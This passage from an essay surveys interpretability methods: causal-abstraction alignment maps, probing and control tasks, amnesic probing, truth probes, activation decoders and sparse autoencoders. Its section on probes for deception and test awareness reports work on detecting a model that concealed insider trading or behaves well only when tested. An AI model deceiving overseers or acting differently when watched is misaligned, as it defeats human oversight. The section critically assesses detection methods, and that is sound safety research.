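4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with room to spare in each layer.
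5. The network gives the correct answer for every input.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random initial weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice. The fifth restricts the theorem more than the slogan "any network, any algorithm" implies, because the algorithm has to give the same answers as the network. For example, the theorem does not imply that a network that completes sentences with "Mary" implements a chess program.

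In the proof, the alignment map gives every activation pattern a code, which is a list of numbers, each of which alone identifies the pattern. This is possible because there are far more real numbers than patterns. An interchange intervention combines one number from the source's code with the rest of the base's code. No ordinary input normally produces this mixed code, so we can choose which activations it stands for. By the third assumption, some activations make the network give the output that the algorithm prescribes for this exchange, and we choose those. We do the same for every other exchange. The network then passes every test because we constructed the map to produce the required outputs.

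Such a map might exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of alignment map. One left the units as they were, one was linear (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), and one was non-linear (a reversible neural network of adjustable size). They first applied the maps to small networks with three layers of 16 units that performed the same-or-different task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the three-gate algorithm matched the networks well in the early layers and much less well in the third, which one might take as evidence about where the network makes its comparisons. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer provided that evidence. The largest non-linear maps even scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

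The next experiments tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on indirect object identification. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the repeated name was the first or the second of the two. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But non-linear maps could also align the algorithm with the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, and they reached 100% accuracy on untrained networks of every size.

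The theorem does not cover networks that cannot do the task, so this result needs another explanation. Translating an untrained network's activations and then translating them straight back changes nothing, so the network still gives useless answers. But every run that counted towards the score included an exchange, and the alignment map had learned what to put back into the network afterwards, so the map could supply the computation that the network lacked.

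Training did not always find a suitable map. For one same-or-different algorithm, which stores the first object and does everything else in the final step, even non-linear maps stayed near 50%. In a follow-up, a map trained on 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1,280,000 examples the training score never passed 55%, so the map was probably too small for the function it had to learn. Non-linear maps matched most of the other algorithms almost perfectly, so the difficulty of finding such maps, which Geiger and colleagues emphasize, applies more to this algorithm than to the others.

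In the most telling experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use known algorithms. The task was to say whether, among three pairs of objects, the first and second pairs both match or the second and third both match. One method works out each "both" and then combines the results with "or". Another checks whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the others does, and then combines the results with "and". The two methods always give the same answer. Some networks were trained to use the first method and others to use the second, and each network was then tested for both. In the layer where training had placed the intermediate variables, the method the network used scored 100% with linear maps, while the other method scored about 75% or 65%. With non-linear maps the difference almost disappeared, so an investigator who had only those results could not have said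 which method a network had learned.

### The dilemma over linear maps

Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers face a dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they assume that networks store information linearly and will miss any variable that a network stores nonlinearly. If they allow every map, a perfect score is not evidence that the network computes the algorithm. Between these extremes, a more complex map generally gives a higher score, and researchers have no accepted rule for how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

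One response is to use only linear maps because they seem to work. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia network was trained, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the network's accuracy, whereas the largest non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis but that they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. The experiment with known algorithms gives the hypothesis some support, since the linear maps picked out the right method. But to make the networks use a given method, the researchers trained them to keep its variables in fixed groups of units. This put the variables in a form that linear maps could find, which ordinary training might not do.

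Some networks store information non-linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence recorded each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as a magnitude. Because the same direction could hold a symbol at several places at once, no linear map could separate those places. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. This is only modest support for linear maps, because they also report that a growing body of work on these networks assumes linearity, and a search with linear maps is unlikely to find an exception.

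Another response is to make the definition stricter. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, report no consensus on which of several related notions of causal abstraction suits which situation. They propose a stronger one that applies to each mechanism separately. For the three-gate algorithm, each gate would need to correspond to a piece of the network that did that gate's work, in addition to running and intervening giving matching results. This would exclude some matches, but Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical examples meet the condition, so we do not yet know whether it would exclude the right ones.

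### Does the match carry over to new cases?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. On their view, a network implements every algorithm that some translation matches to it, because we can use each translation to produce the effects that the algorithm predicts. They add that many of these implementation claims are true but explain little. A good explanation should help us predict what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs and after further training, because we rarely care only about the inputs we have already tried, and we usually cannot list in advance everything that belongs to a task.

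They give the example of a child who can judge whether two shapes, or two faces, are the same. If the child uses the three-gate algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also be able to judge pairs of arrows, because only the inputs have changed. If the child fails, we would conclude that no part of the original process represented sameness in general. For networks, they cite Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict a network's behaviour on altered versions of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two amounts might be altered to give the price in Turkish lira.

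One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. In the main tests, the sentences used to train the map differed from those used to score it but could contain the same names. When the researchers used entirely different names for scoring, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained network. This removes the most embarrassing result, the untrained network's perfect score. The trained network still matched the algorithm perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one. So a test of generalization can reveal when the map, rather than the network, performs the computation, and it doesn't require assuming that information is stored linearly.

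Testing a map on new cases does not remove the dilemma. By the theorem, each algorithm has a map that works on every possible input, including any new case we could try. To exclude such maps, we have to require that a map *fitted to a limited sample* also work on other inputs. Whether it does depends on the network, but also on the investigator's choice of map type, training procedure and sample. The investigator also decides how unfamiliar the new cases must be. The untrained Pythia networks passed on new sentences and failed on new names, and the definition of causal abstraction gives no reason to prefer the second test.

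Testing generalization is also more useful for telling a trained network from an untrained one than for choosing between two algorithms that always give the same output. The two methods for the task with three pairs make the same prediction for every input, and both scored well on inputs outside the maps' training data. Geiger and colleagues argue that we should expect learning systems to find compact solutions and should therefore favour simple algorithms, but neither of these methods is clearly simpler. We might be able to distinguish the methods by fitting the maps on one kind of input and making the exchanges on another, or by training the networks further and checking which method better predicts the changes. Both tests require more than the definition of implementation provides.

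Geiger and colleagues concede much of this. They expect an algorithm to predict well when the network encodes it in "vehicles native to how the system works", and they think the right limits on translation may differ between brains and artificial networks and from task to task. But researchers introduced alignment maps because they did not know which vehicles were native to the network. For now, an investigator who reports that an algorithm matches a network should also report how the same type of map scores on an untrained copy of the network and on kinds of input left out of the fitting.

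## Does a probe show what the network represents or what the investigator looked for?

A probe works like a simple alignment map from a network's activations to labels for one property. The investigator supplies the labels, and a flexible enough probe may score well by learning to do the labelling itself.

### Training a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a language model's activations record each word's part of speech. We can train a linear probe as follows:

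1. We collect sentences in which people have tagged every word as a singular noun, a past-tense verb and so on.
2. We run the network on these sentences and save each word's activations at one layer.
3. The probe gives each tag a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and converts the scores into probabilities.
4. We adjust the probe's weights to lower its average loss. The loss for a word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the probe gave to the correct tag. The network's own weights stay the same.
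5. We test the probe on new sentences.

For example, if there are only two tags and the probe scores a word 2 for "noun" and 1 for "verb", the probability of "noun" is *e*<sup>2</sup>/(*e*<sup>2</sup> + *e*<sup>1</sup>), or about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the word is a noun and 1.31 if it is a verb.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish probing from reverse engineering because the researcher proposes a concept first and then looks for something in the network that corresponds to it. A probe with 45 tags must assign one of them to every word. If the network sorts words in some other way, the probe will not reveal it.

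### Did the probe learn the task itself?

If the activations still identify each word, a large enough probe can memorize which tag usually goes with which word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

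They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random ones right, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The larger probe could have memorized the real tags, though this result doesn't prove that it did, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

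The choice of measure can also change the conclusion about the network. ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech slightly better than its second when measured by accuracy (97.2% against 96.6% with a linear probe), but the second layer is well ahead when measured by selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have its small lead in accuracy because a probe can easily identify words there.

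Control tasks have problems of their own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in the control task, which makes the control unlike language and rather trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which extracts the tags by prompting the network, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it look like the least selective method, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Control tasks assume that only the probe can learn random tags, which is doubtful when the network itself does much of the tagging.

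*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how briefly one can describe the labels given the activations. This measure penalizes a probe that has to memorize, because the description must include what the probe memorized. It resembles Dennett's test for real patterns.

Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them to test for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in activations from a language model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. They compared the probes by AUROC, the probability that a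 probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). All 50 real probes beat their controls, on average by 0.284 for one network and 0.263 for another. Position alone therefore doesn't explain the probes' success, though some other shortcut might.

### Available information and used information

Even a probe that memorizes nothing may find information that the network never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.79% of the time, compared with 82.93%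 for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

Most of this information came from the word embeddings, lists of numbers for individual words that the researchers had taken from an earlier training run. When they started with random embeddings instead, the two scores fell to about 63% and 64%. In another experiment, networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance, though it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

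Neuroscientists have found the same gap in people. Hu and colleagues cite work in which researchers could decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of these signals predicted how people categorized the object.

We can test whether a network uses a property by removing the property and measuring the effect. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model that predicts a word from the words on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. They also removed the same number of random directions to check whether the damage was specific to the property.

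In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and was right 94.12% of the time. A probe for detailed part-of-speech tags scored 89.50%. Removing the tag information reduced BERT's accuracy to 12.31%, compared with 56.47% when information was removed at random. A probe for the beginnings of phrases scored almost as well, at 85.12%, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

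The result for phrases is less clear when BERT cannot see the word. Removing information about the beginnings and ends of phrases then lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while random removal lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. These losses are small, but they suggest that whether a network uses a property may depend on the test conditions.

The 12.31% figure also depended on the removal method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and compared the original method with two that remove far fewer directions. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each method removes the detailed part-of-speech tags.

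| Experiment | Directions removed | Tags removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, original method | 765 | 14.6% | 4.86% |
| Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, mean projection | 45 | 65.39% | 93.85% |
| Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, LEACE | 45 | 70.96% | 94.01% |

In the repeat of the original method, random removal did more damage than removing the tags. This is unsurprising, because removing 765 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activation space leaves only three. With the newer methods, removing the tags still does much more damage than random removal, but the loss is 23 to 29 points instead of 82. So BERT seems to use part of speech, as Elazar and colleagues said, but much of the original damage probably came from losing other information. The newer methods remove only what a linear probe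 can read, so they may underestimate how much BERT uses part of speech.

### Harding's conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses probes to test whether a network represents a property in the philosophers' sense, in which a representation helps explain what a system does. Harding proposes three criteria, which she regards as building blocks for a theory of representation and not as a strict definition:

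- *Information.* The activations carry information about the property. We test this by training a probe that succeeds on new inputs.
- *Use.* The network uses this information for its task. We intervene to make every plausible probe for the property less certain, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. The network's output should then get worse in a way that makes sense given the property.
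- *Misrepresentation.* The activations can be wrong about the property. We take a case where the network made a mistake, change the activations so that probes read the correct value, and see whether the output improves.

BERT's activations clearly meet the Information condition for detailed part-of-speech tags, since the probe scored 89.50% and always guessing the most common tag would score 13.22%. The probe's loss also gives a lower bound on how much information the activations carry. The information that the activations *h* share with the label *Z* is *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z*|*h*), our uncertainty about the label before we see the activations minus our uncertainty afterwards. The probe's expected loss is never less than *H*(*Z*|*h*). With two equally common tags, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, and an average loss of 0.31 nats (0.45 bits) would show that the activations carry at least 0.55 bits. But this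 condition is easy to meet, because the text itself already contains all the part-of-speech information in the activations.

The evidence for Use is good but incomplete. Removing the tags harms BERT's predictions far more than random removal does, at least with the newer methods. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed a coarser set of tags with LEACE, BERT's accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners such as "the" but did not fall on verbs. This makes some sense, because there are few determiners and thousands of verbs, so knowing the category helps much more in predicting a determiner. However, Harding also requires other properties to remain intact. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured how far each method distorted the activations overall, which would not reveal whether removing the tags also removed some of the sentence's grammatical structure.

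We cannot test Misrepresentation by removing information. We would need a case like Harding's hypothetical example, in which BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If this happens because BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb, changing the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

Philosophers disagree about whether this last condition is necessary. Harding includes it because we want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own, so a test for representation does not need to include the possibility of error. It also objects that Harding's account makes representation relative to a task the investigator specifies.

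I think the investigator has more influence through the phrase "every plausible probe". We don't know how BERT's later layers read its activations, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them, and says that which probes qualify is an open problem. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that if we count only information that a linear decoder can read, even the best such decoder will make some mistakes, which we may call misrepresentations, though a more flexible decoder might not make them. The paper adds that information formatted for a merely hypothetical decoder may not be a representation if no other part of the system can access it.

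### Probes for truth

Whether a probe detects the intended property matters most when researchers want a lie detector. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small classifier to tell true sentences from false ones using a language model's activations. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested this method in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and found that classifiers that had worked on affirmative sentences did not generalize to simple negations containing "not".

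Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that such methods are unlikely to work even if networks have beliefs. We label the sentences by what *we* believe is true, and in sentences easy enough to label, truth is correlated with other properties, such as being widely believed. A probe may detect one of these properties instead of truth, and they don't match truth in the cases where we would most want a lie detector.

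Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to do without labels. They turned each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and trained a probe to give them probabilities *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup> that minimize

(*p*<sup>+</sup> − (1 − *p*<sup>−</sup>))<sup>2</sup> + min(*p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>)<sup>2</sup>.

The two terms reward the probe for being consistent and for being confident. A probe that tracks truth can satisfy both, but so can many others. For example, a probe that outputs *p*<sup>+</sup> = 1 and *p*<sup>−</sup> = 0 whenever the question contains the word "banana", and the reverse otherwise, has a loss of exactly zero. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that the same construction works for any yes-or-no property of the questions. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, the trained probe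 tended to detect the word instead of the answer. So even without labels, the investigator's choice of questions still influenced what the probe detected.

In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger and colleagues gave a more specific explanation for the failure on negations. They found two directions in the activations that separate true sentences from false ones. The first, *g*, works the same way for all sentences, while the second, *d*, reverses when the sentence contains a negation. Let *t* be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The truth signal is then *t*(*g* + *d*) in affirmative sentences and *t*(*g* − *d*) in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences will tend to learn the direction *g* + *d*. If *g* and *d* are at right angles, its response to a negated sentence is *t*(|*g*|<sup>2</sup> − |*d*|<sup>2</sup>), so it will call true negated sentences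 false whenever *d* is longer than *g*. Training on both kinds of sentence allows a probe to isolate *g*.

This partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann. The first probes failed because of how the investigators chose their examples, and better examples revealed a direction that generalized. This does not answer Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection, because *g* might still track what people commonly say rather than what the network represents as true.

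### Probes for deception and for noticing a test

A network can output a falsehood by mistake, so a deception probe has to detect more than falsehood. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple material, such as statements a language model produced when instructed to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, including one where the network concealed insider trading. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, which is evidence that the probes detected more than the wording of the training prompts. The researchers still considered the probes insufficient as a robust defence.

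*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tested lie detectors, including probes, on more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four language models. The detectors systematically missed certain kinds of lie, especially those that could not be recognized from the transcript alone. This suggests that the earlier successes relied partly on signs of dishonesty in the text, but auditors most need probes when those signs are absent.

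Researchers also build probes to detect whether a network registers that it is being tested, since it might behave well only during tests. They usually take the average activations for prompts that announce a test and subtract the average for ordinary prompts. The difference is a direction, and researchers score the network by how well this direction separates new examples of the two kinds.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, points out that many prompts can announce a test and that the method doesn't determine which to use. He wrote six ways of framing a task as a test and six ways of framing it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs with identical task text. He built probes from each pair for four networks of the same family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

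Whether the scores rose or fell with the network's size depended on the pair of framings. Keeping the test framing fixed and changing only the "ordinary" one moved the correlation with size from +0.94 to −0.82. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two published studies had disagreed about the direction of this trend, and both results fall within Noël's range. Directions from different pairs were about 68° apart, whereas directions from the same pair on different tasks were nearly the same.

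Noël calculated that differences between the networks accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the scores. This share may be small because the four networks are alike. Their average scores differed by only 0.023, and similar networks will account for little variation however well we measure them. Even so, he estimated that ranking them with a single pair of prompts has a reliability of only 0.018, where 1 is perfect. Unlimited test questions would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541.

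The test questions were also flawed. The examples of testing were artificial multiple-choice questions, while the examples of ordinary use were real user requests, so the two groups differed in format. A direction that carried no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. Noël's claim is about the method, which researchers also use to study truthfulness and refusal to answer. He does not conclude that networks fail to represent being tested.

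### Decoders that answer in words

Some newer methods replace the probe with a second language model. The investigator patches activations from the target network into this *decoder* and asks it a question, such as "What is this text about?" LatentQA, introduced by Alexander Pan and colleagues in 2024, trains the decoder on activations paired with questions and answers. The investigator no longer needs a fixed list of labels, and the decoder can give answers that nobody anticipated.

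But a decoder also makes the problem that control tasks are designed to detect much worse, because a language model, unlike an untrained probe, has already learned a great deal about the world. Suppose we patch activations for the name of a Polish physicist into the decoder, ask where she was born, and get the answer "Warsaw". The target network may have represented her birthplace, or its activations may have conveyed only her name and the decoder supplied the birthplace.

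In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and colleagues found that a language model could do well on the usual benchmarks for describing a target model's activations without access to those activations. Success on these benchmarks therefore does not show that a decoder, the model that writes the descriptions, extracts anything from the activations beyond what is in the input. In controlled experiments where the target and the decoder had different knowledge, the descriptions often reflected the decoder's knowledge instead of the target's.

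Adam Karvonen and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Activation Oracles* (2025), after training decoders on a wider variety of tasks. They trained target networks further to add biographical facts or harmful tendencies, and the decoders recovered some of this information even though it was not in the input text. The decoders had never been trained on activations from such altered networks. Since the added facts were in the target and not in the decoder, a correct answer is good evidence that the decoder read it from the activations. An investigator who doesn't already know what the target has learned cannot check an individual answer this way, and so cannot tell a correct reading from a fluent guess.

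## Do sparse autoencoders recover the network's features or produce their own?

A probe can find only a property that researchers have labelled in advance. Researchers use sparse autoencoders when they don't know which properties to look for. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from the activations alone. Researchers name the directions afterwards, by reading the texts in which each one is active or by giving those texts to a language model. They still have to decide how large the dictionary should be, how to penalize descriptions of an activation that use many directions, and how the autoencoder should calculate those descriptions.

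### A few items from a large dictionary

A sparse autoencoder approximates a list of activations *x* as

*x* ≈ *Dz* = *z*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z<sub>n</sub>d<sub>n</sub>*.

Each *d<sub>i</sub>* is an item in the dictionary *D*, a direction of length 1. The code *z* gives the amount of each item. No amount is negative, and most are zero. An encoder calculates the code in one step, as *z* = *g*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are learned weights and *g* is a simple function that sets most amounts to zero. Training adjusts *D*, *W* and *b* to minimize the average of

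|*x* − *Dz*|<sup>2</sup> + λ(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z<sub>n</sub>*).

The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes the items' total activation, weighted by a coefficient λ that the researcher sets. Some versions penalize the number of active items instead, or fix that number.

Suppose a layer has two units with activations (3, 4), and the dictionary contains *d*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0), *d*<sub>2</sub> = (0, 1) and *d*<sub>3</sub> = (0.6, 0.8). We can write the activations exactly as either 3*d*<sub>1</sub> + 4*d*<sub>2</sub> or 5*d*<sub>3</sub>. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure of faithfulness cannot distinguish between these descriptions, but the sparsity penalty favors the second, because it is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients. If λ is 1, the sum of the squared error and the penalty is lowest when the coefficient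 of *d*<sub>3</sub> is 4.5 instead of 5, since the reduction adds 0.25 to the error and lowers the penalty by 0.5.

*d*<sub>3</sub> is the better answer if it corresponds to a property that the network represents in its own right. But the network may instead represent colour along *d*<sub>1</sub> and shape along *d*<sub>2</sub>, in which case *d*<sub>3</sub> is a blend that is common in the training text. The formula favours *d*<sub>3</sub> in both cases. Researchers justify the penalty by the hypothesis that networks represent many more properties than they have dimensions, but only a few at a time. If that is true, short descriptions are more likely to use the network's own features, but the shortest one still may not.

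### What the encoder can separate

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that the choice of *g* restricts which concepts an autoencoder can find. They treat *g* as a projection. The encoder calculates a list of numbers *v* = *Wx* + *b*, and *g* then moves *v* to the nearest point in a permitted set. JumpReLU needs a combination of two such steps. The table shows what three common encoders do to *v* = (2, −1, 0.5).

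| Encoder | What it permits | Result | Concepts that one item can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Any numbers that are not negative | (2, 0, 0.5) | Those on one side of a flat boundary |
| JumpReLU, with a threshold of 1 | Zero, or numbers above a learned threshold | (2, 0, 0) | Those on one side of a flat boundary |
| TopK, with *k* = 1 | At most *k* positive numbers | (2, 0, 0) | Those that differ from the rest in angle |

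With ReLU, an item is active whenever a weighted sum of the activations is large enough. If three concepts have activations along a line, around −3, 1 and 3, an item can be active for everything above 2 or for everything below −2, but no single cut-off isolates the middle concept. TopK keeps only a fixed number of items active, those with the largest values, so whether an item is active also depends on the others. This allows more flexible boundaries, but every input gets the same number of items, however many dimensions the relevant concept needs.

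Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data with known concepts. They scored each item by F1, which is 1 if the item is active for every example of a concept and for nothing else. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a concept that a straight line could separate from the others, but never more than 0.5 on a concept that no straight line could separate. (An item scores 0.5 if, for example, it is active for all of the concept and all of two other equally common ones.) In another test, five concepts occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK brought the error for a concept below 20% of that concept's variance only when *k* exceeded the concept's dimension, so even the smallest concept needed a *k* of 8. The other encoders used more items for the larger concepts and kept the error below 20% for nearly all of them.

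The team then designed an encoder called SpaDE to handle both difficulties. It measures how far activations are from learned points, and makes the amounts add up to 1. SpaDE scored 1 on both two-dimensional concepts. Its items were also the best match for parts of speech in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, and for classes of photograph in DINOv2, an image-processing network.

The artificial data give the clearest support because the researchers built the concepts into them. For the transformers and DINOv2, the researchers used parts of speech and image classes as the concepts, so a low score could mean either that the encoder missed a concept or that the network does not organize its activations by those labels. SpaDE also relies on the assumption that distance separates concepts, and all the tests used concepts that exclude one another, so Hindupur and colleagues do not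 recommend it for every purpose. Their results are good evidence that different encoders find different things, but they don't establish which encoder to trust on a network whose concepts we don't know.

The encoder can also affect the angles between items in the dictionary. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) considers an encoder that uses the dictionary's directions as its weights and has no constants. It calculates the amount of *d*<sub>1</sub> by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in *d*<sub>1</sub> and adding up the results. If *x* = *z*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub>, this gives *z*<sub>1</sub> + ρ*z*<sub>2</sub>, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The answer is correct only if ρ or *z*<sub>2</sub> is zero, so training pushes items that are active together towards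 right angles. Constants or separate encoder weights reduce this pressure, and Costa and Tolooshams found the expected differences in autoencoders trained on a Pythia network. A right angle between two reported features may therefore be a product of the encoder.

### Concepts that persist or form curves

Using this penalty amounts to assuming that the concepts at one token are unrelated to those at the token before, and are equally likely at every position. For a passage of text, the total penalty is a sum with one term for each item at each token. Minimizing this sum is equivalent, after suitable scaling, to looking for the most probable code when an amount *z* has a probability proportional to *e*<sup>−λ*z*</sup>. Adding the penalties corresponds to multiplying these probabilities, which treats the amounts as independent.

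Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that language models violate this assumption. A passage about chemistry usually stays about chemistry, and they report that the number of dimensions the concepts occupy grows systematically as a text continues. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the activations at each token into a part predictable from the context and a new part. This method also relies on an assumption, but one that has some evidence from the activations.

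Another assumption is that each concept has its own direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines concepts that vary continuously. In Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week lie along curves or curved surfaces. To check that the network uses these shapes, the researchers gradually moved activations from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The network's output probabilities also changed smoothly.

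An autoencoder can represent such a curve in two tidy ways. A small group of items can span the whole space that contains the curve and trace it through their changing amounts, or each item can cover one stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders mix the two, with many redundant items that each respond to an awkward range of values. In their synthetic test, which combined known curves and surfaces in 128 dimensions, small groups of items reconstructed the shapes best when about four items were active at a time.

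The code still preserves the curve in these cases, because it must keep the shape of the activations to reconstruct them. But someone who inspects one item at a time will not see the curve. Bhalla and colleagues could often recover the shapes afterwards by grouping items that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. They suggest that the group, rather than the single item, should count as the feature.

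### Training the autoencoder again

If sparse autoencoders recover features that are already in the network, two of them should find the same features when only the random starting weights (set by a number called the seed) differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this. They paired the items of two dictionaries one to one so as to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the dictionary directions and once using the encoder weights. An item counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.)

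For Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 32,768 items, the two runs shared 42% of their items. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 items, the two runs shared only 30%. The team then compared nine runs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of the items in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

One of the items that appeared only once responded to abbreviated country names in citations of the United States Supreme Court, and a language model given that description could predict fairly well where the item would be active. Its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. So a single run can miss things people would find meaningful.

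How much the runs agree depends on the investigator's choices. Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and as more items were active at once, and it rose with longer training. ReLU autoencoders agreed more across runs than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller ReLU dictionaries found that dictionaries trained from different seeds shared over 90% of their items. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing activation space rather than a list of the features the network "truly" uses.

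This test may exaggerate the disagreement, because two dictionaries can differ in every item and still describe the same region. Suppose the activations for some concept are spread evenly around a circle. Nonnegative combinations of three directions in its plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, can produce every point on the circle. Directions at 60°, 180° and 300° can do the same with the same average sparsity penalty. But each direction is 60° from the nearest ones in the other set, giving a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the usual threshold the two dictionaries share no items.

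Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this on a larger scale. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 items, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an item reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the network was different, the dictionaries were smaller, and the test compared only the dictionary directions. Most items reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none.

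The unstable items mattered less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable items for every stable one, to make up for their lower activity, but removing the unstable ones still had much less effect on both the reconstruction and the network's predictions. The unstable items also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% of those for stable items.

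Individual unstable items rarely came back, but the space they spanned was similar from run to run. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable items in one dictionary did almost as well on another. This is a good reply to the claim that unstable items are random artefacts, but it would be stronger if the space were small, because large spaces overlap more by chance. By the team's measure, the space has an effective size of 59–65% of the available dimensions, and a random space of that size would already contain about 60% of the squared length of an average direction.

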